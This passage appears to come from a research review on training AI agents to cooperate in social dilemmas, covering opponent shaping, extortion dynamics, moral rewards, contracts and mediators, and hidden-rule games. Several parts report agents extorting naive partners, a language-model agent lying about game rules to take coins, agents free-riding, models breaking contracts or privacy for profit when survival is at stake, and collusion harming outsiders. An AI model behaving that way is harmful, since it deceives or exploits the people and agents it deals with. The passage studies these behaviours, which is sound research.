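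LOLA also assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) points out that this is inconsistent when both agents use LOLA, because each expects to shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped. LOLA's computation also grows with the square of the number of parameters, and Piche and colleagues note that this makes the original method impractical for language models.

### Learning from a partner's whole history

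*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) removed the need for access to the co-player's internal workings. The agent plays a series of episodes against a co-player that updates its policy after each one, and the agent is trained to raise its reward over the whole series. This makes the co-player's learning part of the environment, so the agent can discover by trial and error which behaviour makes the co-player more cooperative later.

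A learning-aware agent needs a long memory to see how its co-player changes. It receives the history of all the episodes so far, while a "naive" co-player bases its actions only on the current episode. Meulemans and colleagues used a recurrent network called Hawk, whose computing time and memory use grow only in proportion to the length of the history.

A complication is that co-players usually learn from a batch of B games played in parallel. An action in one game affects the co-player's next update only slightly, but the updated policy then plays in all B games. The new training rule, COALA-PG, weights each action in a game by

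(1/B) × (reward still to come in this episode of this game) + (1/B) × (reward from all later episodes of all B games).

It multiplies this weight by the usual policy-gradient term, ∇ log π(action | history), which points in the direction that makes the action more likely, and sums the results over all actions and games. On average, this sum equals the gradient of the reward for the whole series.

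Suppose there are 100 parallel games, and defecting gains the agent 1 point now but makes the co-player slightly less cooperative, which lowers the agent's later reward by 0.02 points in each game. The true effect is 1 − 100 × 0.02 = −1, so the agent should cooperate. An earlier method, M-FOS, divides the later rewards by 100 but not the current one, so it compares a gain of 1 with a loss of 0.02 and favours defection.

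### From extortion to cooperation

Before testing the rule on neural networks, Meulemans and colleagues analysed a simple case in which they could calculate expected rewards exactly. Each policy in this case consists of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

They found that learning-aware agents extort naive learners. An agent extorts its partner by rewarding it just enough to make cooperation its best reply, while keeping the larger share. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent might cooperate seven times in ten after its partner cooperates, and never after its partner defects. A partner that always cooperates then averages 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points per round, while one that always defects soon gets only 1. The partner therefore learns to cooperate, even though the extorting agent averages 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.6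 points.

Two agents that had learned extortion became cooperative when they met. In the example, two copies of the extorting policy would soon be stuck defecting against each other, earning 1 point each, and either would do better by cooperating more. Each agent thus pressures the other to cooperate, and both become more cooperative.

Agents also learned to cooperate in a mixed group of naive and learning-aware agents, even if they began by always defecting, but not in a group of only learning-aware agents. Playing naive learners shows an agent that its behaviour can change a partner, so it moves from defection towards extortion. Playing other learning-aware agents then leads it from extortion to cooperation. Without naive learners, the agents never see a partner learn, so they don't move from defection to extortion.

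This account also explains why LOLA worked. A LOLA agent simulates its partner taking a small learning step from the partner's actual policy, so it shapes a learner while also playing against another shaper. When Meulemans and colleagues increased the number of simulated steps to 20, the simulated partner moved too far from the real one. Both agents then tried to extort each other and earned little.

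The neural-network experiments showed the same pattern. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with COALA-PG extorted naive learners and cooperated with each other, although nobody told them which kind of co-player they had. Groups trained with M-FOS, or with a version of COALA-PG that ignored the parallel games, ended up defecting. COALA-PG agents also ended up defecting when the researchers removed the naive learners.

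The second environment, CleanUp-lite, requires a longer series of actions. Two agents share a small grid with a river on one side and an orchard on the other. Each apple is worth 1 point. Dirt keeps appearing in the river, and apples stop growing when there are three or more patches of it. Each agent would prefer to pick apples while the other cleans. An agent can also "zap" the other, which usually freezes it for five steps.

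When COALA-PG agents trained in a mixed group played with each other, they earned more, shared the cleaning more evenly and zapped each other less than agents trained by the earlier methods. They were less fair to naive partners, leaving them most of the cleaning. The naive agents still earned more than they did with partners trained by the other methods, because less zapping and a cleaner river meant more apples.

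### Working out the partner within one game

The mixed group needs two kinds of agent, one that learns quickly and one that watches it learn. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) showed that a single agent can fill both roles. A network with memory can adapt during an episode without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. Within each episode, it behaves like a fast naive learner, while training slowly adjusts its weights across episodes.

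To make agents adapt in this way, the Google team gave them a varied pool of co-players. Each agent played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy with five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. Each episode lasted 100 rounds, and the team did not tell the agent who its co-player was. Because the best reply to one fixed strategy can be a poor reply to another, the agent had to work out whom it was playing from the first few rounds.

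Weis and colleagues tried two training methods. The first, A2C, is a standard form of reinforcement learning. In the second, Predictive Policy Improvement, a network learns to predict the next action, observation and reward. Before each move, it simulates 15 rounds ahead and makes actions that lead to higher predicted rewards more likely. The researchers then retrain it on the new games. Both methods used small recurrent networks with 128 hidden units.

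In ten runs of each method, the agents learned to cooperate with each other. The researchers then tested the explanation one step at a time, using agents trained by the predictive method:

1. An agent that trained only against fixed strategies learned to identify its opponent and settle on the best reply within an episode.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion: it exploited the first agent's readiness to adapt and took the larger share of the reward.
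3. They trained two such extorting agents against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more within an episode, and training then made this more cooperative behaviour permanent.

An agent's ability to adapt therefore exposes it to pressure. An agent that always defects can't be extorted or persuaded to cooperate. The varied pool keeps agents adaptable, because always defecting does badly against fixed strategies that reward cooperation.

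Two further experiments removed the need to infer what kind of co-player the agent faced. In one, the researchers told the agent which fixed strategy it was playing, or that it was playing another learner. In the other, they removed the fixed strategies from the pool. Both ended in mutual defection. Presumably, an agent that knows it is playing another learner can use a separate policy for that case, and nothing then prevents that policy from learning to defect, as in ordinary independent learning.

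The mechanism was less reliable with A2C. When Weis and colleagues trained two extorting A2C agents against each other, the agents moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they later returned to defection. The fixed length of 100 rounds is also a weakness, because nobody can punish a defection in the last round, and a player who expects that defection has less reason to cooperate in the round before. Weis and colleagues consider 100 rounds long enough for networks this small to behave as if the game had no end, but a more capable agent might count the rounds and defect near the end.

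VentureBeat described the study as training a language model agent, but the experiment used no language models, and its only game was the iterated prisoner's dilemma. VentureBeat also reported advice from Meulemans, a co-author, that developers should train language model agents with partners that have different prompts, fine-tuning or policies. This advice is a reasonable extension of the study's idea beyond what the experiment tested.

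### Reciprocity in language models

Piche and colleagues did train language models to reciprocate, using a cheaper form of opponent shaping called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than expected. Ordinary training weights an action by the agent's own advantage, A₁. Advantage Alignment adds a term that includes the partner's advantage, A₂:

weight at step t = A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k), summed over earlier steps k.

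The number γ gives recent steps more weight, and β sets the strength of the added term. If things have gone well for the agent recently, the sum is positive, and training reinforces actions that help the partner. If they have gone badly, training discourages those actions. The agent learns to return good or bad treatment while still pursuing its own reward. The method needs access to the partner's rewards only during training.

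Piche and colleagues applied this to Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model. The agents averaged 2.96 points with each other in a version of the iterated prisoner's dilemma with neutral labels for the actions. Without the added term, they averaged 1.0, the score for constant defection.

Another game, Trust-and-Split, requires conversation. Each player is privately dealt rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages and then propose how many coins to take. Together they earn the most points if they tell the truth and give the coins to whoever values them more. The table shows average points per round. "Greedy" agents were trained on their own reward, and "cooperative" agents on the sum of both players' rewards.

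| First agent | Second agent | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained with Advantage Alignment lost little to greedy partners and gained much of the benefit of cooperating with each other. They also took some advantage of unconditional cooperators, as expected of agents that pursue their own reward.

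The researchers then trained new agents to beat a fixed opponent. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with low reasoning effort, the new agent learned to take most of the coins, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock. Against an Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate because it could not gain by exploiting its opponent.

The method is still fragile. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with a different model, Olmo3 7B, broke down and produced malformed text.

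### New opponents and new games

These experiments are fairly good evidence that reciprocity can carry over to new opponents. Weis and colleagues' agents adapted to strategies drawn at random, and Piche and colleagues' agents coped with greedy partners that had trained separately. But each agent had trained in the game used to test it. Meulemans and colleagues trained separate agents for the prisoner's dilemma and CleanUp-lite, and Piche and colleagues did the same for each of their three games.

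An agent that has learned "after a defection, choose B" will fail if B is the cooperative action in the next game. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* defines what such an agent needs instead.

This 2025 paper studies a class of repeated games with the same actions but different payoffs. It defines a meta-strategy as a rule that takes the agent's own payoffs and the history of play and returns a probability for each action. To reciprocate in a new game, an agent using such a rule has to work out which actions help the other player and which hurt.

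Mali (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Complex Game-Theoretic Scenarios*, trained agents on families of games. The method adapts RL², a form of meta-learning in which a recurrent network carries what it has learned from one episode to the next. Two learning agents play games with new, randomly drawn payoff matrices and are rewarded for adapting quickly. Mali reports that the agents adapted to varied games of this kind, and describes the work as a theoretical proof of concept.

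The two families were coordination games, in which the players want to match, and zero-sum games, which are purely competitive. Neither has the mix of shared and conflicting interests that makes reciprocity useful. The measure of success, Nash regret, would also be a poor guide in a social dilemma. It adds up how much each player could gain by changing strategy alone, so lower is better. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection has a regret of 0, while mutual cooperation has a regret of 4, since each player could gain 2 by defecting. *Meta-Learning in Games* (2023) proves that learners can use experience of similar games to reach an equilibrium, including in games with mixed motives, but everyone may defect in that equilibrium.

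*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test of transfer between social dilemmas. It first shows that language models often cooperate less when they can see more of the past, as happened in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when it saw the last two rounds and 20.6% when it saw the last 80. Replacing the real history with an invented cooperative one of the same length restored much of the cooperation, so the models were reacting to what the record contained. In Mali's earlier work on a public goods game, by contrast, longer histories helped agents cooperate after they had trained in the game. A long record seems to help only an agent that has learned how to respond to it.

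Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned a small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences in a public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rose by 14.7 to 79.3 percentage points across the four games, three of which were not in the fine-tuning data. It almost always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, where the actions had different names.

This is real transfer to new games, but it may not be transfer of reciprocity. The reasoning examples ended in cooperation 98% of the time, and each model played copies of itself in the main experiments, so a model that had only become more willing to cooperate would have scored just as well. The difference matters when a partner is greedy, and *SODE* (2026) finds that some language models are already so cooperative that others can easily exploit them. A stronger test would pair the fine-tuned model with a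 defecting partner in an unfamiliar dilemma, then measure whether it stops cooperating and whether it starts again once the partner cooperates.

Reciprocity also has limits that better transfer would not remove. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) studies only two players because a defection then has one possible source and punishment can affect only that player. In a larger group, an agent that punishes a defector by no longer contributing to a common project also punishes the members who cooperated. Reciprocity also gives agents no reason to consider people who cannot retaliate. VentureBeat's example of mutual defection is two pricing algorithms that keep undercutting each other. If they learned to cooperate, their customers would pay more.

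## How can an agent weigh its own goals against the effects on everyone else?

Reciprocity does not protect people who cannot retaliate, so researchers have looked for broader ways to make agents consider others. Some researchers change the agent's reward to include other people's results. Others change the rules of the game instead, so that even a selfish agent does best by cooperating.

### Putting other people's results into the reward

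The simplest mixed reward is

(1 − w) × own reward + w × group average,

where w is 0 for an agent trained only on its own reward and 1 for an agent trained only on the group's.

Consider a public goods game. Five players each have 1 unit, which they can keep or put into a common pot. The game triples the pot and shares it equally among all five, including those who put nothing in. A player who contributes gives up 1 unit and gets 3/5 back, a loss of 0.4. The group as a whole gains 2 units, so its average rises by 0.4. Contributing therefore raises the mixed reward only if

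0.4w > 0.4(1 − w), which means w > 0.5.

If the game doubles the pot, a contributor loses 0.6 and the group average rises by 0.2, so an agent contributes only if w exceeds 0.75. An agent with w = 0.6 therefore contributes when the pot is tripled but keeps its unit when the pot is doubled, although contributing helps the group in both games. A change in payoffs can thus turn a cooperator into a free rider even if its values stay the same.

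With n players and a pot multiplied by m, the threshold is w = (n − m)/(n − 1). For fifty players and a tripled pot, it is 47/49, or about 0.96. A weight that produces good behaviour in a small team may therefore be too low in a large one.

An agent could instead learn the weight in each environment. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) describes agents that learn how to share rewards as they interact. Their learning rule is designed to lower the "price of anarchy", which is the group's welfare under perfect coordination divided by its welfare when self-interested agents reach an equilibrium. This ratio is 3 in the tripled game (15 units divided by 5) and 2 in the doubled game. The method improved results for each agent and for the group in several social dilemmas. But an agent needs experience of a new game to learn its weight there, and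 the group may suffer while it learns.

A mixed reward also depends on who belongs to the group. Suppose the pot pays for a project that pollutes a river, and each contribution harms people downstream by 3 units in total. A contribution to the tripled pot brings the group a net gain of 2 units, so society loses 1. The agent with w = 0.6 still contributes, because its mixed reward leaves out the people downstream and rises by 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08, and a higher w would increase that gain.

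One could count the outsiders in the average. If there are five of them, each contribution lowers the ten-person average by 0.1, and no value of w makes contributing worthwhile. But in the harmless version of the game, a contribution now raises the average by only 0.2, so the threshold for w rises from 0.5 to 0.67. The agent with w = 0.6 would then stop contributing to harmless projects as well as polluting ones.

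### Rewards based on comparison

Other rewards depend on how an agent's results compare with everyone else's. Psychologists use the term social value orientation for a person's preferences about how to divide rewards between themselves and others. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) expresses this as an angle. The angle is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if the others' average reward equals its own, and 90° if the others get everything. Each agent has a target angle and learns to maximise

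own reward − w × (gap between the target angle and the actual one).

Using a target angle produces different behaviour from using the group average. Suppose an agent has a target of 45° in the tripled game and the other four agents contribute. If it contributes too, everyone gets 3 units and the gap from its target is zero. If it keeps its unit, it gets 3.4 and the others get 2.4, which is an angle of about 35°. Keeping the unit therefore gains it 0.4 units but opens a gap of almost 10°, so it contributes if w is above roughly 0.041 units per degree. In the doubled game the threshold is 0.045, so a weight of 0.05 works in both. If nobody else contributes, however, the agent keeps its unit, because by contributing it would lose units and fall far behind the others. Such an agent cooperates only when enough others do, which protects it from free riders but can leave a whole group in which nobody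 contributes.

*Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* reports that agents trained in groups with mixed orientations learned more general and more successful policies than agents trained in groups with a single orientation. This resembles the earlier findings on partner diversity, but here the partners differ in their goals as well as in how they play.

Inequity aversion reduces an agent's reward for having more than others, for having less, or for both, with a separate penalty for each. In the tripled game, an agent that free rides alone gains 0.4 and ends up 1 unit ahead of everyone else, so a penalty of more than 0.4 per unit of advantage makes free riding a net loss. In the doubled game, the penalty must exceed 0.6.

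*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) tested both penalties in games where the harm from selfishness comes later. The penalty for being ahead worked best in public goods games, where somebody has to do the work. In a game that required players to clean up waste, groups of five agents with this penalty earned a large collective return, with two of the five consistently doing much of the cleaning. This required enough agents to have the penalty, as one would expect, because an agent surrounded by free riders is not ahead of anyone and so is not penalized for joining them.

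The penalty for being behind worked better where players were tempted to take too much from a common resource. Agents with this penalty punished those who took too much, and a few such agents were enough to make the whole group cooperate. Timing mattered for both penalties. When the experimenters delayed the penalty for being ahead, its benefit disappeared, which suggests that it had helped by giving the agent an immediate signal about an action whose harm would come much later.

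### Moral rewards for language models

Tennant and colleagues applied the same idea to language models. They fine-tuned a model by reinforcement learning on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, using explicit moral rewards instead of human ratings. Some rewards were based on deontological ethics, which judges an action by whether it breaks a rule. Such a reward might penalise defecting against a partner who has just cooperated. Others were based on utilitarianism, which judges an action by its consequences, and might add the two players' points together.

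*MoralReason* (2025) accepts that the trained model applied its moral framework in other games, but argues that this is weak evidence of generalisation because the test games closely resembled the training game and the training took many steps. The objection seems essentially right to me whenever both are small matrix games, because a model that has learned to pick the option with the larger total payoff will look moral in both.

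A second study, *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), fine-tuned GPT-4o on worked examples generated from explicit formulas, instead of on rewards. The "rational" formula counted only the player's own payoff, while the "moral" formula gave half the weight to what the player would get if everyone acted as it did.

In theory, this universal test transfers better than the group average. In the five-player game with a tripled pot, each player gets 3 units if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does, a difference of 2. If an agent gives that difference a weight of κ, contributing is worthwhile when 2κ > 0.4(1 − κ), or κ > 0.17. The threshold is 0.375 for the doubled pot and about 0.32 for fifty players with a tripled pot, so an agent with κ = 0.5 contributes in all three games. The same agent would still pollute the river, because the people downstream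 are not players.

After relatively few examples, the fine-tuned models behaved very differently from ordinary GPT-4o, but their actions did not always match their stated beliefs about the other player. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer. The rational version always proposed an equal split, which can be sensible for a selfish player that expects others to reject unfair offers. But as the responder it accepted only 56% of the time, even though a selfish player should normally accept any offer that leaves it better off than rejecting.

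The strongest sign of transfer beyond matrix games comes from *Pedagogical Games*, which used moral rewards to train a language model on numerical games containing no moral language. The training cut harmful actions by up to 35% in interactive environments with quite different content. This happened only when the model trained on iterated public goods games, not two-player reciprocity games, and when the games' complexity suited its ability. Public goods games may work better because they make an agent consider a whole group, including members it cannot single out for reward or punishment, while a two-player game rewards it for keeping track of one partner.

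Practice in several games can also lower agents' payoffs. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had agents play a series of increasingly complex games before a public goods game with punishment, and the agents' payoffs fell by 27.4%. Madmoun and Lahlou conclude that the results of such a curriculum depend heavily on its design.

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) notes that ethical constraints encourage cooperation but can make models easier for selfish agents to exploit. Its experiments put language models in dilemmas where the most profitable action was wrong, such as breaking a contract or violating users' privacy. The models did not consistently choose the ethical action, and more capable models did not generally behave better. The models' choices varied with the type of game and with whether their survival was at stake, so ethical behavior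 in one setting did not reliably predict behavior in another.

### Changing the rules instead

The second approach requires much less of the agent. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of rule change, which it calls cooperation mechanisms. A mechanism must leave players free to act as they could before, and it can't add points from outside.

The study used four dilemmas. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0. The public goods game has three players and multiplies the pot by 1.5. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5, and the cheaper seller gains at the other's expense, so each has a reason to undercut the other until both reach $2. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to give $4 to a partner who already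 holds $1. The partner quadruples the money and decides, without seeing the investor's choice, whether to share it equally.

Under **repetition**, the same players meet again and can see the last three rounds. This is the direct reciprocity described in the previous section. After each round there is an 80% chance of another, which is high enough to make cooperation a rational choice in all four games.

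**Reputation.** Players change partners every round but can see how a new partner behaved in its recent games. One version also shows how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. In theory, players need this extra information to tell whether a partner that defected last round was exploiting a cooperator or punishing a cheat.

In **mediation**, players can let a mediator choose for them, and the mediator's whole plan is public. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good plan is to cooperate for both players if both delegate and to defect for a player who delegates alone. If one player delegates, the other gets 2 points by delegating too and at most 1 by acting for itself.

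**Contracts** let players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does. Suppose each player who cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma collects 2 points from the other. A cooperator ends up with 2 points whatever the other player does, and a defector ends up with 1. When both cooperate, the payments cancel out.

For mediation and contracts, each model had to devise and propose its own mediator or contract. The players then voted on the proposals and played under the winning one.

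Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Much stronger models have appeared since. They told each model to maximise its own points, gave the actions neutral labels, and tried every combination of models three times. The table shows average payoffs on a scale from 0, where everyone defects, to 100, where everyone cooperates.

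| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7.2 | 2.1 |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 58.7 | 99.2 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32.1 | – |
| Reputation, wider record | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 22.7 | – |
| Mediation | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 69.5 | 100.0 |
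| Contracts | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80.1 | 99.9 |

Without a mechanism, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Contracts were the only mechanism that worked well in all four games. One good proposal was often enough, because the other models could vote for it and then had little left to work out. Mediation was less successful in the public goods game, partly because the weaker models proposed poor plans and often declined to delegate even to a good mediator.

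Repetition did best in the trust game, but several models opened with defection in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. Reputation was the least effective mechanism, and it did worse with the wider record. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. Tewolde and colleagues prove that a cooperative equilibrium exists under repetition, mediation, contracts and the wider-record form of reputation. For the mechanisms that depend on future rounds, those rounds must be likely enough. But universal defection is also an equilibrium, so the proof doesn't show which equilibrium the players will reach.

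The last column comes from a simulation of competition between the models. It starts with equal numbers of each and runs for 1,000 steps, in which models that earn more become more common. Cooperation became almost universal with repetition, mediation or contracts, while the little there was without a mechanism mostly disappeared. The method does not work for reputation, where partners keep changing. The simulation only changes how common six fixed models are, so it cannot show what would happen if developers trained new models to look for loopholes in a contract.

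These results matter for transfer because the same models handled every combination of game and mechanism from a written description, without practising. However, the games were small and some are famous. The models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect this may be because it is simple or appears often in training text.

Some cooperation problems can be solved without a contract. In a stag hunt, the players do best if they all hunt the stag, but anyone who tries it alone loses out. Nobody gains by abandoning a successful hunt, so the players only need to be confident that the others will join. Madmoun and Lahlou found that letting four agents exchange a single word raised cooperation in such a game from 0% to 48.3%. Tewolde and colleagues left this kind of non-binding talk out of their comparison because it cannot remove the incentive to defect in a true social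 dilemma. In their stag hunt, contracts helped less than any other mechanism, apparently because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B had trouble reasoning about them.

### Would good values survive competition?

Tewolde and colleagues argue that training agents to be prosocial may fail under real incentives. It works only if the people who build or deploy an agent choose to do it, and anyone who profits from free riding has a reason not to. They also cite findings that training models to reason has made them less cooperative, and a long record of independent learners that end up defecting in one-off dilemmas. A mechanism avoids these problems because it makes cooperation in a selfish agent's own interest.

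Their simulation gives this argument some support. GPT-4o, the one model that often cooperated without a mechanism, earned the least and nearly disappeared from the population. But GPT-4o is a poor stand-in for an agent with good values, because it sometimes recognised which action was best and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Tewolde and colleagues left fine-tuned agents for future work, so nobody has yet tested a model with moral training in this simulation. A model that cooperates conditionally, like the one Piche and colleagues trained, might do considerably better than GPT-4o.

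The argument's main weakness is that rules need someone to enforce them. In the experiments, the software carried out every payment and every mediator kept to its published plan. *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (Centre for Human Progress, 2026) points out that punishing a defector usually requires the punisher to give something up, which makes enforcement a cooperation problem of its own. Everyone in a group benefits when someone punishes a free rider, but each member would prefer that someone else did it. Sanctions can also uphold harmful norms as effectively as good ones.

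An agent in a new setting may also find no court, no trusted mediator and no way to transfer anything of value. Repeated interaction can work without a third party, but the players must meet again. In a single encounter with a stranger, an agent may have only its own values to rely on, and those may be unstable. The Centre for Human Progress cites a 2026 study in which four leading models changed their moral judgements in up to 22% of cases when the same considerations were presented in a different order.

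Current evidence suggests that enforceable rules are more dependable than trained values, because such rules have worked across several games and under competitive pressure. Trained values have a less certain record, but they are the only protection where no enforceable rules apply. An agent meant for unfamiliar environments therefore needs both, and it must be able to tell whether such rules apply.

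### What should count as a good outcome?

Either approach needs a measure of success. The group's total reward is the obvious one and is easy to compare, but it can hide a very uneven result. With contracts in the public goods game, Tewolde and colleagues' models averaged 1.44 points, close to the 1.5 they would get from full cooperation. Yet Claude averaged only 0.85, less than the 1 point it would have got if everyone had defected, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. Claude's score varied widely between repeats, so the exact figure is unreliable, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" when using contracts.

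In the trust game, once the investor has handed over the money, the two players have 20 points between them whether the partner shares or keeps everything. A mixed reward based on the group average therefore gives the partner no reason to share, however high w is. Inequity aversion does give it a reason, because keeping everything earns the partner 10 points more than sharing but puts it 20 points ahead of the investor. A penalty above 0.5 per point of advantage is then enough to make it share. A designer who wants fair results has to include distribution in the measure, because a larger weight on the total will not produce fairness.

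The result also depends on how long the group is measured. A group that strips an orchard may have the highest total at the end of a short episode and the lowest a year later. Even when the resource lasts, cooperation can decline as free riders do better and others copy them or drop out. Simulating competition between models is one way to check for this, and it can reverse a ranking. Repetition looked much weaker than contracts at first but was almost equal to them after selection.

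Effects on outsiders are the easiest to miss, because better cooperation within a group can make them worse. If the five players with the polluting project sign a contract to contribute, the group gains 10 units and the people downstream lose 15. The contract looks like a complete success if only the group's welfare is measured. Tewolde and colleagues warn about this problem in their discussion of collusion. A familiar example of collusion is price-fixing by sellers.

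One remedy is to include the outsiders in the contract, an idea that goes back to the economist Ronald Coase. Each contribution harms the people downstream by 3 units and benefits the group by only 2, so they could offer 2.5 units for every contribution the players withhold, and both sides would be better off than with the pollution. But the people downstream would then be paying others not to harm them. A rule that made the players compensate them in full would also stop the project, without its victims having to pay. Total welfare is the same under both rules, so comparing totals can't show which rule is fairer. The Centre for Human Progress suggests contractualism, which ties right and wrong to what the people affected could agree to, as one standard for such questions. Some of those people, such as the river's future users, cannot take part in any negotiation, so somebody has to decide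 on their behalf how much their losses count before the agents start to bargain.

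## Does cooperation last when the rules of a social dilemma are unfamiliar?

In most of the experiments on conflicting interests so far, the agents had practised the game or could read its payoffs in the instructions. An agent in a new environment may have neither advantage. It then has to learn how the environment works while deciding how much to do for others, and what it learns can change that decision.

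*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) takes two well-known social dilemmas, hides some of their rules, and gives teams of language models five attempts at each version. The models discovered many of the hidden rules, and most of the models then scored better. But in one game the shared work fell to fewer and fewer agents, and in the other every team used up the resource it depended on.

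### A river and an orchard

Both games come from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent tests, and in both an agent earns points by eating apples on a grid. Clean Up poses the same problem as CleanUp-lite, the two-player game described earlier. A clean river is a public good that makes apples grow for everyone, but cleaning it earns no points.

Commons Harvest resembles HarvestPatch, described earlier. The orchard starts full and nobody has to work, but an eaten apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby, and it grows back faster when more remain. A patch that agents have picked bare does not regrow.

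*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides versions of both games with fixed rules, and OpenSocialJax adds hidden ones. In its version of Clean Up, waste has one of five hues and one of three shades. Agents have to turn dark waste into mid, mid into light, and light into water, using tools they make by picking up two basic tools in order. There are four basic tools, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 ordered pairs. Five of the pairs each clear light waste of one hue, one lightens mid waste of any hue, and one lightens dark waste of any hue. The other nine do nothing. The game can give the first of the seven effects to any of 16 pairs, the second to any of the remaining 15, and so on, which makes

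16 × 15 × 14 × 13 × 12 × 11 × 10 = 57,657,600 rule sets.

In the new Commons Harvest, apples have five possible colours and pass through three stages: unripe, ripe and over-ripe. For each colour, the game matches three reward levels to the three stages in one of 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders. It matches three regrowth speeds to the stages in the same way, so each colour has 6 × 6 = 36 possibilities and five colours have

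36⁵ = 60,466,176.

The stage that pays best may therefore be the one after which the tree recovers most slowly.

These totals exaggerate how much the games differ in practice. One hue dominates the river in each episode, so a team mainly needs three of the seven working pairs, and there are only 16 × 15 × 14 = 3,360 ways to assign those. Every agent also learns from the instructions that apples need a clean river, that cleaning helps everyone, and that a patch eaten bare produces nothing more in that trial. The agents have to discover which tools work and which apples give rewards, but they already know that cleaning and restraint matter. Changing the rules this way alters the task more than moving the pots in a kitchen does, but much less than introducing an entirely new game would.

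Guo and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and five open models. Each team had five copies of one model. Each episode used one map and one set of hidden rules for five trials of up to 400 steps. Each trial started with a dirty river or a full orchard.

The agents could not send messages, and each saw only its surroundings and its own score. Software recorded what each agent's actions had revealed about the rules. Each agent also kept notes on how to play and, after each trial, condensed them into a short list of lessons for the next trial. Each agent was told that only the apples it ate itself would count for it. Each model played only three episodes of each game, so differences between models with similar scores could easily be due to chance.

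### More skill, fewer cleaners

The agents learned as they played the river game. In the first trial, most of them spent between a fifth and a third of their steps testing tools, and most teams needed about 60 to 70 steps to clear their first tile. From the second trial on, the agents almost stopped testing, and most teams cleared a tile within 25 steps. Almost every model's score rose between the first and second trials. Claude Opus 5.5 kept its higher score after that, but the scores of several other models fell again.

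To see how widely a team shared the cleaning, Guo and colleagues calculated the effective number of cleaners:

1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄² + s₅²),

where each s is one agent's share of the tiles the team cleared. If all five agents do a fifth of the work, the result is 5, and if one does everything, it is 1. If one agent clears half the tiles and two others clear a quarter each, it is 1/(0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625), or about 2.7. For nearly every model, this number fell from trial to trial.

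A lower number could mean that some agents were free-riding or that the team had divided the labour. Total cleaning helps distinguish the two. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning about as much as before, and their scores held steady or rose, which suggests they divided the labour. Teams of GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less and earned less in later trials, which suggests free-riding.

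The effective number of cleaners may understate how widely agents shared the work, because it appears to count only the shots that turn light waste into water. In one trial, a GPT-6 Sol agent saw one teammate clear 12 tiles, another lighten 11 and a third lighten 4. If this had been all the team's work, the measure would have been 1, but counting all 27 useful shots would have made it about 2.6. Some of the apparent decline in sharing may therefore come from agents dividing the work into stages, with some lightening waste and others clearing it. This is less of a problem for the four models whose total cleaning and scores both fell.

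### Why experience weakened restraint

The notes of one GPT-6 Luna team suggest how free-riding spreads. In the second trial, one agent ate 39 apples without entering the river. A teammate cleared 49 tiles, spent 114 steps in or beside the river and ate nothing. Based on their own scores, the first agent had reason to keep harvesting and the second had reason to clean less. The first agent's apples depended on the cleaning, but neither score reflected this.

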